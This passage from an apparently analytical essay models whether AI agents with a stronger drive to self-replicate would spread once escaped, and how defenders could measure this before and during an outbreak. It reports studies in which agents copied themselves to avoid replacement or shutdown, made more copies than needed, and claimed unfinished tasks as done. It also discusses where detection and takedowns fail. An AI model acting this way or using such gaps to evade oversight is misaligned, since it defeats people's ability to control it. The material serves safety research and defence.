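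The example is extreme, but the same thing happens in a version where every class leaves a few successors in every class. In that version, the population shrinks by about 45% per generation in the long run under either set of rules alone and doubles when they alternate. The growth depends on timing, since Cadotte proves that this population dies out if each set of rules always stays in force for at least two generations. Defenders who alternated between searching rented servers and household devices could run into the same problem if agents moved at the same pace, though nobody has shown that they would. Measurements of s under each set of rules may therefore not predict which type gains when the rules change, because a type that moves at the right time has an advantage that doesn't show up in either measurement.

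Interactions between types can also change total numbers without changing s. In another of Cadotte's examples, two lineages each shrink by a quarter per generation when alone, but each leaves more successors when the other is common. If both start at one unit of abundance, their total rises from 2 to about 128 in 15 generations, while either lineage alone would fall to about 0.01. Because the two are otherwise identical, s stays at zero. If both start at a quarter of a unit or less, they decline together.

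Selection can also make a population less safe even if no individual agent changes. In Cadotte's example, 90% of agents have a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised copy at each opportunity and 10% have a 51% chance, so the average is 6%. The high-risk type leaves twice as many successors as the low-risk type. The average rises to 10.1% after one generation and 16.4% after two, so a population that started below an 11% limit exceeds it by the second generation. Over eight generations with ten opportunities each, the expected number of unauthorised copies is 22.3, compared with 4.8 if both types left equally many successors.

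The time until the population exceeds such a limit depends on s. If the high-risk type had the running example's s of +0.034 per day, the average would reach 11% after about 24 days. With an s of +0.13, it would take about six days. Cadotte assumes that the high-risk type reproduces faster, rather than deriving this from the unauthorised copying, so the example gives no evidence that s is positive. If s were negative, the average would fall and the population would stay within the limit.

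When s changes sign during an outbreak, a population's average rate of copy attempts can rise above a limit and later fall back below it, even though no agent changes its own rate. In the example with a million hosts, the resident attempts to copy itself 0.5 times a day and the variant once a day. The average exceeds 0.6 attempts per day from about day 25 to about day 160.

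## Estimating the coefficient before an outbreak

Before agents escape and multiply, nobody can measure s by tracking the ratio of two types, so it has to be estimated from its parts. The first part is the difference in attempt rate between the two types (Δa), followed by the yield and losses of each attempt. These are then combined to give a range and a sign for s. Propensity comes first because the accounting equation multiplies everything else by Δa. If two agents differ only in drive and attempt copies equally often, s is zero however weak the defenders are. If a test gets wrong which of the two tries more often, the estimate of s will have the wrong sign even if the other estimates are right.

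### Copying on instruction

The best-known tests come from Pan's group at Fudan University. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave agents running on two open-weight models the task "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Neither model refused in any of its ten trials. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) ran ten trials on each of 32 systems, and 11 of the systems succeeded at least once. The prompt again told the agent to replicate itself, and it also named the destination and supplied the login details. The success rate rose with the model's score on a public test of general ability (correlation 0.69), as one would expect if the trials measured skill.

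Wired conflated two experiments when it reported that 11 models replicated after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". All 11 were explicitly told to replicate. Only one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the prompt about being killed, in a single run, and that agent set up a program to restart itself on the same machine. The 11 successes are therefore not evidence that models copy themselves to survive.

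A trial that opens with an order to copy fixes the attempt rate in advance. Only compliance and success can then vary, so the trial estimates p. Even compliance differs between models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B declined 62% of its first-machine runs for Palisade Research, though that task involved breaking into a computer, and the model may have objected to the hacking rather than to the copying.

One Fudan scenario left out the order to copy. The Qwen2.5-72B agent received a file announcing that a new version would replace it, along with a request to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during the upgrade. It copied itself to another machine. This is closer to spontaneous copying, but the request to keep running gave the agent a reason to copy itself, and the file may have suggested the idea by mentioning self-replication as the reason for the upgrade. The evidence is also limited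 to one successful run by one model.

Elicited tests are more informative about a lineage that inherits its instructions. In the 2024 study, agents told to replicate and to pass the order on did so, but their message told the copy only to replicate, not to pass the order on again. That chain would end with the second copy. In another test, the researchers added code that ordered the agent to copy itself whenever it received a shutdown signal, and the new copy carried the same code. Palisade Research's chain across four countries needed only one prompt, which each copy handed on, and took 2 hours and 41 minutes, according to Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF*. If somebody deliberately released agents with an order to spread, the order would cause them to replicate, so the right test would include it.

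### Copying when nobody asks

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents without telling them to replicate. The agents, built on 21 models, ran as services on a server cluster, where each could start more copies of its own service with a standard command. In one setting, the load on the service rose and the agent had to bring it back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept removing copies and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model had ten trials per setting. The main measure was the overuse rate, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task needed.

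| Model | Overuse when load rises | Overuse when copies are being removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B (with reasoning) | 80% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Success rates would not have shown these differences. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial under rising load, but over ten trials Qwen made 66 copies and Claude made 20, the number the task required. The order of the two models reverses in the other setting, so if they were the two types in an outbreak, Δa would have one sign on a busy network and the opposite sign on a network that defenders were clearing.

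The reversal may be partly an artefact. For the second setting, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-72B replicated successfully in eight of ten trials, yet they count no copies, so their count must cover something narrower than successful replication. The increase in the Claude models' overuse under threat is too large to dismiss in the same way.

Agents with the same average number of copies can also differ in how they copy. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B with reasoning each made 38 copies under rising load, but Qwen3-32B exceeded the need in eight trials and GPT-4o in only one. The task needed two new copies, so GPT-4o made at most 18 in its other nine trials and at least 20 in the one where it exceeded the need. An agent that usually makes no more copies than needed but occasionally makes 20 at once would have a very different chance of triggering a takedown from one that always makes a few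 too many.

Copying was a legitimate solution in both settings, and the agents had permission to use the cluster. The overuse rate therefore measures how freely a model adds copies of itself when copying is part of its job. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing unauthorised copying when they forbade the agents to consume cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying, and o4-mini's replication rate fell from 90% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues report that the Claude models ceased all replication, but their results show Claude Sonnet 4 still replicating in all ten trials, though it never made more copies than it needed. When they added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini's rate rose from 20% to 30%. One extra trial out of ten is too little to support their conclusion that survival pressure makes models disregard constraints.

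*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from the same Shanghai laboratory, evaluated 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025. Its self-replication tests now include the scenario in which an automatic process keeps removing copies. This design is better than ordering an agent to copy itself, but it has the same limits as the earlier one. It shows what an agent does when its job depends on having copies, and an escaped agent may have no such job.

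Estimating an attempt rate from any of these results also requires knowing how long the agents were observed. If agents make no attempts during T agent-days, the rate is probably below 3/T per day (a 95% upper bound, assuming that attempts occur independently). The Fudan trials of larger models lasted up to two hours. If ten such trials were run without an order to copy and no agent made an attempt, they would only show that the rate was below about 3.6 per day, which is seven times the rate of the resident in the running example. Ruling out a rate of 0.01 per day would take 300 agent-days without an attempt, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

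The AI Security Institute's post introducing the *RepliBench* benchmark suggests that ability may be the main barrier to autonomous replication, since models in other experiments had already tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights elsewhere. Those experiments show that models can see independence as useful for a goal they have been given, but not how often they would act on that idea in ordinary work, which Δa depends on.

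### Testing whether drive is inherited

A difference between two agents in their propensity to replicate matters only if their copies keep it, so a propensity test should also include two generations of their copies. If two agents attempt 0.5 and 0.6 copies per day but their second-generation copies attempt 0.5 and 0.55, half the difference has disappeared.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on a different trait. They let agents rewrite the file that held their core instructions during 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. How much an agent rewrote depended on its model, and agents that started with strict security instructions mostly left the file alone. The researchers then gave one agent's rewritten file to four models and exposed each to 30 attempts to hijack it with hidden text. One to six fewer attacks succeeded against each model than before.

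So a text file can carry a behavioural tendency from one model to another, though differences of one or two attacks could be chance. A tendency to replicate might transfer less well, because developers train models against unauthorised copying and a line in a notes file would have to overcome that training. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with opportunities to copy in place of the hijacking attempts.

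### From task scores to the components of fitness

The accounting equation also needs values for p, g, d₀, q and K. RepliBench, the UK benchmark introduced earlier, divides autonomous replication into four abilities and tests separate tasks for each, which can help estimate some of these values. Obtaining weights and replicating onto new computers bear on p, and obtaining resources bears on g. Persistence bears on d₀, and also on q where it involves avoiding human control.

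In 2025, the best model had a more than 50% chance of passing at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of 20 on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They never passed a simulated identity check, which required a fake ID and a matching selfie, and had trouble setting up copies that would keep running.

Experiments in 2026 ran the whole sequence from access to a working copy, so they have superseded these scores as evidence on p, but they have done less to replace the results on persistence and resources. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian article that relays TechCrunch, still lists continuous access to servers, payment and identity checks as obstacles outside the laboratory. In it, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says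 that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment already set up to run powerful models, such as inside an AI company. A separate estimate for that environment would make sense, since p would probably be high there and METR's work suggests that K would be too.

Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can badly overestimate or underestimate p. Suppose an attempt has four stages and a model has a 50% chance of passing each at least once in ten tries. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in 16. But a 50% chance in ten tries means only about a 7% chance per try, so the chance of passing all four stages on the first try is about 1 in 50,000. The right figure depends on how often an agent can retry against a real target.

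Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can overestimate an agent's chance of completing them all if each stage was tested from a clean start. An agent that continues from its own half-finished work inherits its earlier mistakes, which is where the small models tested on household devices went wrong. The product can also be too low, because some targets are easier than others at every stage. Suppose an agent gets through each of two stages 90% of the time on half of all machines and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50% at each stage, so the product is 25%, but it gets through both stages 41% of the time.

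Some stages are also alternatives. An agent that can't pass an identity check can't rent a server in its own name, but it might still run on a captured machine. Entering the failed check as a zero in the product would make p zero even for an agent that didn't need to rent. The institute avoids this mistake by claiming only that models which can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by the routes it considered. It doesn't claim that success on every task would guarantee replication.

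Task scores also mix skill with willingness. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. These behaviors lower the measured p even though the model may have the skill. An estimate of s has to count refusals in a and failed attempts in p.

Any value of p also needs a date, because p may change as models improve. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

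### A competition between two drives

Researchers could measure s directly by letting two types of agent compete, instead of calculating it from its components. Microbiologists do this with bacteria, and *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* describes such competitions as the gold standard for measuring fitness.

*A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* (Wiser and Lenski, 2015) describes the standard method for measuring relative fitness. Researchers grow two strains separately for a day in the test conditions to acclimate them, then mix them in one flask. They count each strain at the start and again after 24 hours, telling them apart by a harmless genetic marker that makes one strain's colonies a different colour. Measuring how fast each strain grows alone is easier but captures only part of fitness.

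For agents, the two types would run the same model with the same skills and tools, and differ only in an instruction or a fine-tuned tendency that sets how readily they copy. An elicited test like Fudan's would be useful here as a check. When told to copy, both types should succeed equally often, or else the variant differs in skill as well as drive. The researchers would put equal numbers of both on one isolated network with a simulated defender and count the copies that can themselves copy. With V for the number of variants and R for the number of residents at the start (i) and the end (f) of t days,

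$$s = \frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{V_f}{V_i} - \ln\frac{R_f}{R_i}\right]$$

Wiser and Lenski divide one logarithm by the other, and some microbiologists define s as that ratio minus one. For the running example, that definition gives 0.23, which is easy to mistake for a daily rate. The actual s is 0.034 per day.

The labels used to tell agent types apart need to be tested for any effect on fitness. *Pervasive gene deregulation underlies adaptation and maladaptation in trimethoprim-resistant E. coli* confirmed that its marker had no effect on fitness under any of the growth conditions used. The equivalent test for agents is to run two identical types under different labels, which should give an s of zero with each simulated defender.

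This is harder with agents than with bacteria because there are far fewer agents, while bacteria number in the millions. If a run starts with 20 residents and 20 variants from the running example with K = 1, after ten days there would be about 90 residents and 126 variants on average, which gives the correct s of 0.034. But if copies appear and disappear independently, the estimate from a single run has a standard error of about 0.036, so about one run in six would show the wrong sign. Ten runs would reduce the standard error to about 0.012, enough to establish the sign with reasonable confidence. A variant that tries twice as often as the resident has an s of 0.17, so a single run would usually show its sign. That wouldn't give the sign for a slightly more eager variant, because returns may diminish between the two.

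Large fitness differences also make the coefficient harder to estimate. Wiser and Lenski found that measurements became less precise as the fitness gap between two strains grew, because the weaker strain became too rare to count accurately. They tried starting with more of the weaker strain and using a rival of intermediate fitness, but neither change improved precision across 480 competitions. If agents were taken down in linked groups of ten copies, both types would shrink. To have 20 copies of the variant left after ten days, a test would need to start with about 81, and each takedown would remove a large part of what remained.

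Researchers would need to repeat the same competition at several levels of crowding, because s changed sign in the million-host example as hosts filled up. *Variation in the Fitness Effects of Mutations with Population Density and Size* reports competitions between bacteria at two starting densities that differed about 50,000-fold. For agents, researchers could vary the share of free machines. The 33-machine network on which Guan and colleagues tested their worm would be too small even for the starting populations described here.

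A competition of this kind could show whether extra attempts yield fewer copies, whether the drive survives several generations, and whether the components predict the outcome when both types share machines and alarms. It can't measure q or K for the real internet, because the researchers choose how the simulated defender behaves. In the running example, raising K from 5 to 10 changes the sign of s. The most useful result would be the value of qK at which s crosses zero, which others could compare with evidence on real defenders. That value would depend on how many machines on the test network were vulnerable. Agents that recognised the simulation might also behave differently from escaped ones.

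The experiment would itself be risky because it requires agents that replicate without human help, and OpenAI's test environment failed to contain its models in July 2026. Researchers could reduce the risk by making a "copy" start only a simulated agent on a simulated machine. They could still measure attempt rates and competition, but p would become another assumption.

### Combining the uncertainty

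If compute is ample and the two types differ only in attempt rate, the sign of s depends on whether p exceeds qK. The table gives s per day for a variant that makes 0.1 more attempts per day than the resident.

| | qK = 0.06 | qK = 0.3 | qK = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | +0.004 | −0.020 | −0.050 |
| p = 0.4 | +0.034 | +0.010 | −0.020 |
| p = 0.8 | +0.074 | +0.050 | +0.020 |

Six of the nine cells are positive, but that share depends on which values the table includes, so it isn't the probability that s is positive. Adding a row for p = 0.01, which is plausible for open-weight models on the real internet, adds three negative cells and lowers the share to six of twelve. Adding a column for qK = 0.01 to the original table raises it to nine of twelve.

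Estimating the probability that s is positive requires a judgement about how likely each value of p and qK is. If the three values of p have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the three values of qK have probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and p and qK are independent, the probability is 37%. Reversing the order of the probabilities for qK raises it to 64%. Independence is doubtful, since a more skilled agent might both succeed more often and attract less attention.

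The table also assumes that an additional attempt yields as much as an average one. In the middle cell s is +0.010, but it falls to −0.005 with the diminishing returns from the earlier worked example. A shortage of compute can also make s negative in this cell, because p = 0.4 no longer outweighs qK = 0.3 once g falls below 0.75 for both types. For a model with p between 0.06 and 0.4 and qK between 0.06 and 0.6, the estimate of s ranges from −0.054 to +0.034 per day, so its sign is unknown.

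Measuring exposure and linked losses (qK) would narrow the estimate more than further work on success rates (p). Contained experiments already suggest that p is 0.4 or less for most open-weight models copying themselves, which leaves the top two rows of the table. Learning p exactly would not settle the sign, because each of those rows contains both signs. Learning qK would settle it in four of the six cells, since both rows are positive at 0.06 and negative at 0.6. For a stronger model with p between 0.4 and 0.8, learning qK would again settle four of six cells, and learning p would settle three.

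Defenders could estimate qK without releasing any replicators by staging harmless imitations of copying attempts on networks whose owners had agreed. They would record how often responders acted and how many linked machines they shut down. For a model with p = 0.1, s is positive only if qK is below 0.1. If each takedown removes one copy, about 30 imitations without a takedown would support qK being below 0.1 at the 95% confidence level. If each takedown removes ten copies, it would take about 300 imitations without a takedown.

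## Estimating the coefficient during an outbreak

Exposure and linked losses are the hardest quantities to estimate before an outbreak. During one, defenders would be removing copies, so changes in the ratio of variants to residents would already reflect those losses. Responders could therefore estimate s by counting both types on two dates. The main difficulty is that they would see only some of the copies, and those would not be a random sample.

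### Telling the types apart

Responders would have several sources of evidence, each with gaps.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seized machines | Weights, prompt and notes, and often the machine's history | Machines nobody has found |
| Network traffic | Transfers of weights, searches for new hosts | The instructions, and so often the type |
| Honeypots (decoy machines that look vulnerable) | Copying attempts and where they come from | Attempts on other targets |
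| Model providers' logs | Prompts and requests of agents that rent a model | Agents that run their own weights |

Responders would be able to identify types most clearly from seized machines, because a copy keeps its weights and inherited text on the machine. They could group copies by those files, then check whether the groups differ in their drive to replicate by counting attempts per copy per day in the logs, or by running seized copies in a contained test.

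Grouping agents by how often they try to replicate would be a mistake. Suppose every agent has the same inherited rate of 0.5 attempts per day. About 27% of them would make five or more attempts in a week by chance. Those agents would leave more copies, so they would seem to have a selective advantage, but their descendants would not inherit it.

The best precedent is Mirai, a worm that began infecting cameras, routers and other small devices in 2016 and joined them into a botnet. After its source code became public, rival operators released dozens of variants. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al.) distinguished them by comparing the password lists in 1,028 malware samples and the control servers they contacted. *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Griffioen, 2022) used data from 7,500 honeypots run for six weeks to identify 39 variants by the names in the commands they sent.

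Labels like these would probably be less stable for agents. Bonifacic quotes Michael Bailey, a co-author of the Mirai study, who points out that people had to adapt Mirai to each new type of processor. Agents might do such work themselves, though Bailey doesn't think Anthropic has demonstrated this convincingly. An agent that rewrites its own notes could also change the text that responders use to classify it. Even with Mirai, a password list was not a reliable sign of descent, because smaller variants copied passwords from larger ones.

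### The basic estimate

Responders would estimate the coefficient as in a contained competition, by dividing the change in the log of the variant-to-resident ratio by the number of days. The formula uses only the ratio, so they can work from samples instead of full counts.

Suppose responders examine 200 machines and find 20 variants, then examine another 200 machines 21 days later and find 40. The variant's share has risen from 10% to 20%, and s is about 0.039 per day. The standard error depends on the four counts:

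$$\frac{1}{21}\sqrt{\frac{1}{20}+\frac{1}{180}+\frac{1}{40}+\frac{1}{160}} \approx 0.014$$

The 95% interval for the selection coefficient runs from about 0.011 to 0.066. The coefficient is reasonably clearly positive, but the largest plausible value is six times the smallest.

Public health laboratories used the same method for SARS-CoV-2. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* (Gill, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a website, updated weekly, that plots the log of each variant's ratio to a reference variant over time and takes the slope of the line as s.

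A shorter interval gives a much less precise estimate. If the two samples are seven days apart, the same s raises the variant's share from 10% to about 13%, and the standard error is about 0.045, larger than s itself. A longer interval may average over real changes in s, which can change sign as free hosts run out. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* used 21-day windows, which covered more than four generations of infection. The running example's resident makes a copy every five days, so three weeks would also cover about four of its generations.

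Rare variants need far larger samples. If the variant in the running example starts at 1% of copies, a sample of 200 machines would contain about two copies of it at first and four after three weeks. Bringing the standard error down to 0.014 would take about 1,750 machines at each sampling. Responders would also have to detect the variant first. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* gives the example of a virus variant that starts as one infection in 10,000, grows at 0.1 per day and is somewhat easier to detect than other variants. Laboratories would need to sequence 21 samples a day to have a 95% chance of finding it before it passed 1% of infections.

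These errors assume that responders draw machines independently and at random, which they rarely would. If they find machines by tracing shared accounts, and each account leads to ten copies of one type, 200 machines give only about as much information as 20 independent ones. The standard error increases to about 0.044, and a rise from 10% to 20% is no longer enough to establish the sign. Gill and colleagues' database records why a laboratory sequenced each sample, which separates routine surveillance from outbreak investigations. Responders could similarly record why they examined each machine and leave those they found by tracing out of the estimate.

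### When one type becomes easier to find

Let c be the chance that responders find a variant copy divided by the chance that they find a resident copy. The observed ratio of variants to residents is c times the true ratio. If c is the same in both samples, it cancels out of the estimate of s.

In the virus example, the variant is about 1.37 times as easy to detect as the others. If its true share rose from 10% to 20%, a survey would show about 13% and 25%. Both shares are too high, but they still give an s of 0.039 per day.

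A change in c does not cancel out of the estimate. If the variant's relative detectability rises by 50% over the 21 days, the estimate increases by ln(1.5)/21, or about 0.019 per day. About half of the estimated 0.039 would then reflect easier detection rather than growth in the variant's true share. Such a change is quite likely, because defenders who notice a new type tend to write a rule for finding it.

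Better coverage can bias the estimate in the other direction, even when no rule favours either type. Suppose that responders detect copies through their attempts and have few sensors at first. The variant makes 20% more attempts than the resident, so responders are about 20% more likely to find one of its copies. If they then add sensors until they find nearly every copy, that difference disappears, and the estimate of s is too low by about 0.009 per day, a quarter of the true value in the running example. The bias is larger for a variant with a much stronger drive.

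Responders could correct for a new detection rule by running it alongside the old one. If both rules find 160 residents in the same week, but the old rule finds 30 variants and the new one finds 45, the variants' relative detectability has risen by half. Responders could then subtract 0.019 from the estimated coefficient or use the old rule for both samples. They could also keep some sensors unchanged throughout the outbreak.

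The day of the week can also affect the estimate, for example if company security teams find one type on weekdays and automated tools find the other at any time. In *Global estimates of the fitness advantage of SARS-CoV-2 variant Omicron*, adding up the data by week removed nearly all the reporting anomalies. The model's average error in Omicron's share was 2.5 percentage points with weekly data and 5.3 with daily data.

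### Counting machines and counting copies

Internet addresses are a poor guide to the number of infected machines in a botnet. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, but the botnet peaked at about 600,000 infections. Many internet providers regularly change their customers' addresses, so one infected camera can appear as dozens. Antonakakis and colleagues instead counted the hosts that were searching for victims at the start of each hour.

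Griffioen could follow individual infections from one address to the next because a flaw in Mirai's random number generator gave each infection a recognisable signature. Infected devices moved to a new address after 33 hours on average. These moves affected 62% of infected addresses in Germany and 6% in South Korea. A variant that spread from South Korea to Germany would therefore appear to gain on its rivals in a count of addresses, even if its share of infected machines was constant. If its average number of addresses per machine rose by half in 21 days, the spurious gain would again be 0.019 per day.

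A count of public addresses can also be too low, because several machines in one home or office can share an address. In Griffioen's study, 8.9% of the infected devices carried more than one variant at a time, so a count that allowed only one variant per device would miss some copies.

Counts of new infections were also misleading. Griffioen found that 88.5% of new infections were on devices that malware had infected before. Mirai disappears when a device restarts, and the device is often reinfected within hours. In an outbreak of agents, responders would need to count a restart and reinfection as one loss and one new copy, or ignore both. Counting only the new copy would inflate the estimated growth rate of whichever type restarted more often.

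Even a perfect count of machines would not give the number of agent copies. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, 15 TV boxes together ran a single model. If a variant switched from running each copy on one large machine to spreading it over 15 small ones during the 21 days, counting machines would add a spurious 0.13 per day to s. In their replication test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A survey would have found eight infected devices, none of which held the model that did the copying. Responders would have to test a sample of seized copies to find out how many could copy themselves.

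One of the main tools for counting botnets might also miss agents. Griffioen recorded traffic to about 65,000 unused internet addresses, roughly one in 65,000 of all addresses. An infected Mirai device tries many random addresses per second, so packets from the same infection arrived about seven minutes apart. An agent that made one attempt every two days on a random address would reach this network once in 130,000 days, and 10,000 such agents would together reach it about once every two weeks. The network would detect agents sooner if they scanned many addresses before each attempt, but it might never detect agents that chose their targets carefully.

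### Other reasons for a growing share

A type's share can grow because a source keeps releasing unauthorised lineages of it. Mirai is an example. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen counted an average of 27,182 newly infected devices and 26,757 cleaned ones per day, and calculated that each infection caused 1.0033 others, which is barely enough for the worm to sustain itself. He concludes that Mirai and its variants would die out without continuous bootstrapping, meaning infections seeded from outside the botnet. A variant could therefore gain share because its operator seeded more infections, even if its copies did no better than those of other variants.

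Releasing one copy of an agent variant per day when 20 copies already exist would add 0.05 per day to the apparent s. At 200 copies, the same release rate would add only 0.005. An estimate that falls as the variant spreads is therefore a sign that releases may be inflating it, though crowding can cause the same pattern. Parentage records could distinguish the two causes, since released copies have no parent among the known machines.

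Chance can also give a type a large share early on, for example if its first copy lands in a network full of weak machines. Gill and colleagues guard against this by highlighting virus variants that rise in several provinces at once. A variant with no advantage, equally likely to rise or fall in each of five independent networks, would rise in all five only about 3% of the time. This check fails if the networks aren't independent, as when one person released the variant in all of them.

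Defenders can alter s by changing what they do. Gill and colleagues note that the estimated selection on virus variants changed after British Columbia introduced restrictions on 30 March 2021. Responders who fit one line to data from before and after a change in takedown rules would get an average that describes neither period.

A third type can also distort the estimate if responders compare the variant with everything else. If the population is 20% variants, 40% residents and 40% a third type that grows 0.17 per day faster than the resident, the variant's s is still +0.034 against the resident but about −0.05 against the rest of the population combined. Using one fixed reference type, as Gill and colleagues do, avoids this.

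The hardest problem is that variants that differ in drive may also differ in other traits. *Investigating the cause of a 2021 winter wave of COVID-19* assumes that a virus variant's growth advantage combines easier transmission, escape from immunity and longer infections. The variant's share alone isn't enough to separate these effects. Similarly, the variant in the running example gains 0.034 per day by trying to replicate 20% more often, but a variant that tried as often as the resident and succeeded 46.8% of the time instead of 40% would gain the same amount.

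Mirai again shows how large this effect can be. One variant, MASUTA, added the default password of an old video recorder to its list and grew from 810 to 3,455 infected devices in Vietnam in a single day. If its rivals' numbers were steady, s would be about 1.45 per day, even though the new password did not change the worm's propensity to replicate.

Among agents, an instruction to copy more often might sit in the same file as a useful note about gaining access. Copies would inherit both, so the instruction could spread even if it slightly lowered fitness. To test for this, researchers could swap the notes between seized copies of the two types and run the contained competitions already described. If the advantage followed the notes, the instruction would not be its cause.

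### Measuring gains and losses separately

With good records, responders could estimate the copying and removal rates directly. In the earlier example, the variant attempts to copy itself twice as often as the resident but takes fewer precautions. Suppose responders have complete records of 1,000 copy-days for each type (a copy-day is one copy running for one day), and the records match the expected rates exactly.

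| | Resident | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in the logs | 500 | 1,000 |
| New working copies linked to a parent | 200 | 400 |
| Removals set off by an attempt | 30 | 100 |
| Other removals | 20 | 20 |
| Growth rate per day | +0.15 | +0.28 |

The difference in growth rates gives an s of 0.13 per day, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the events are independent. Both types succeed in 40% of attempts, so the variant is no more skilled. But its exposure per attempt is 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the resident. If the variant had differed only in drive, s would have been 0.17. Its weaker precautions reduced s by 0.04. The change in the variant's share would have given the same s without separating these two effects.

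Seizure records alone can easily overstate removal rates. Suppose responders track copies of both types for ten days from each copy's start, and calculate removal rates from only the copies they seized. Every seized copy lasted less than ten days, so both types would seem short-lived. The estimated removal rates would be about 0.22 per day for the resident and 0.25 for the variant, instead of the true 0.05 and 0.12, and the difference between them would shrink from 0.07 to 0.03. Including the copies still running at the end of the ten days corrects this.

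Gaps in parentage records cause a different error. If the logs link only 60% of new copies to a parent, the copying rates appear to be 0.12 and 0.24 instead of 0.20 and 0.40, and s falls from 0.13 to 0.05. An equal gap for both types doesn't affect the log-ratio estimate, but it changes this one because the method subtracts rates. If the log-ratio estimate is much higher, the records may be missing descendants of the variant, or somebody may be releasing it from outside.

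Parentage records also let responders look for a fitter lineage without choosing types in advance, because a fitter lineage branches faster in a family tree. In simulations in *Quantifying the predictability of evolution by analysis of coalescent rate variation*, family trees could reveal an advantage as small as 0.01 if the sample was large, or a variant that made up only 5% of the population if its advantage was large.

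Parentage was harder to establish for Mirai, because an infected device only reported the victims it found to a server, and a separate program installed the malware. Griffioen could still estimate how long infections lasted, since each infection's signature showed when it began and its last packet showed roughly when it ended. In one network, infections by the variant MIORI lasted 106 minutes on average before the device restarted, and those by MASUTA lasted 32. Infections by another worm, Hajime, lasted nine times as long as the network's average. Griffioen suspects that some malware makes certain devices restart, so removal rates measured in one network may not apply in another, even for the same type of malware.

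### Takedowns that reach some networks first

When a takedown starts in some networks before others, responders can use it as a natural experiment to estimate its effect on s. Suppose s is +0.034 everywhere until one provider begins closing all the accounts linked to any copy it catches. Over the next three weeks, s averages −0.024 on that provider's machines and +0.030 elsewhere. The small fall elsewhere, 0.004, probably comes from crowding or some other change that affects every network. Subtracting it from the provider's fall of 0.058 leaves a fall of 0.054 as the estimated effect of the takedown.

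If the variant makes 0.1 more attempts per day than the resident, dividing by that difference gives a rise of 0.54 in qK, the expected number of copies lost per attempt. An increase in K from 1 to 10 with q at 0.06 would produce the same rise. Contained tests cannot measure this rise for real defenders, so the comparison would be very valuable. But with 200 machines in each sample, the standard error would be about 0.028, and the effect would be barely distinguishable from chance.

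The comparison could also mislead if the provider acted first because it had the worst outbreak, or if agents moved from its machines to the others. Randomizing the order of takedowns would solve the first problem, but responders might reasonably refuse the delays this would require.

A takedown's effects are harder to interpret without a comparison group. *Mirai and Its Heirs*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the number of internet-exposed devices of the type the Kimwolf botnet mainly targeted fell immediately after the botnet's takedown, but has since returned to roughly the level of a year earlier. The figures don't show whether the takedown caused the fall, but they suggest that a shortage of hosts can be temporary, so an s measured just after a takedown might not last.

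### What to report

A responder's report should give the estimate of s with its interval, the dates, the environment and the detection method. For the first example, it might read: "s = +0.039 per day (95% interval 0.011 to 0.066), 3 to 24 March, rented servers at two providers, about 60% of suitable machines free, 200 machines per sample, detection rule unchanged." It should also define the two types and give their measured attempt rates, so that readers can tell whether the type that was spreading faster also had the stronger drive to replicate.

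The dates matter because estimates go out of date quickly. Early in the pandemic, Canadian laboratories took nearly three months on average to share virus sequences, and they later brought the median below 21 days. In the example with a million hosts, s was above +0.1 on day 25 and near zero by day 46, so an estimate delayed by even three weeks would be badly outdated.

A description of the environment needs to include which networks the samples came from and how many hosts were free, because both can change the sign of s. Publishing the full detection rule could help agents avoid it. Responders could instead number each version of the rule and publish the date of each change and its measured effect on the relative detectability of the two types. Others could then correct the estimate without learning how the rule works.
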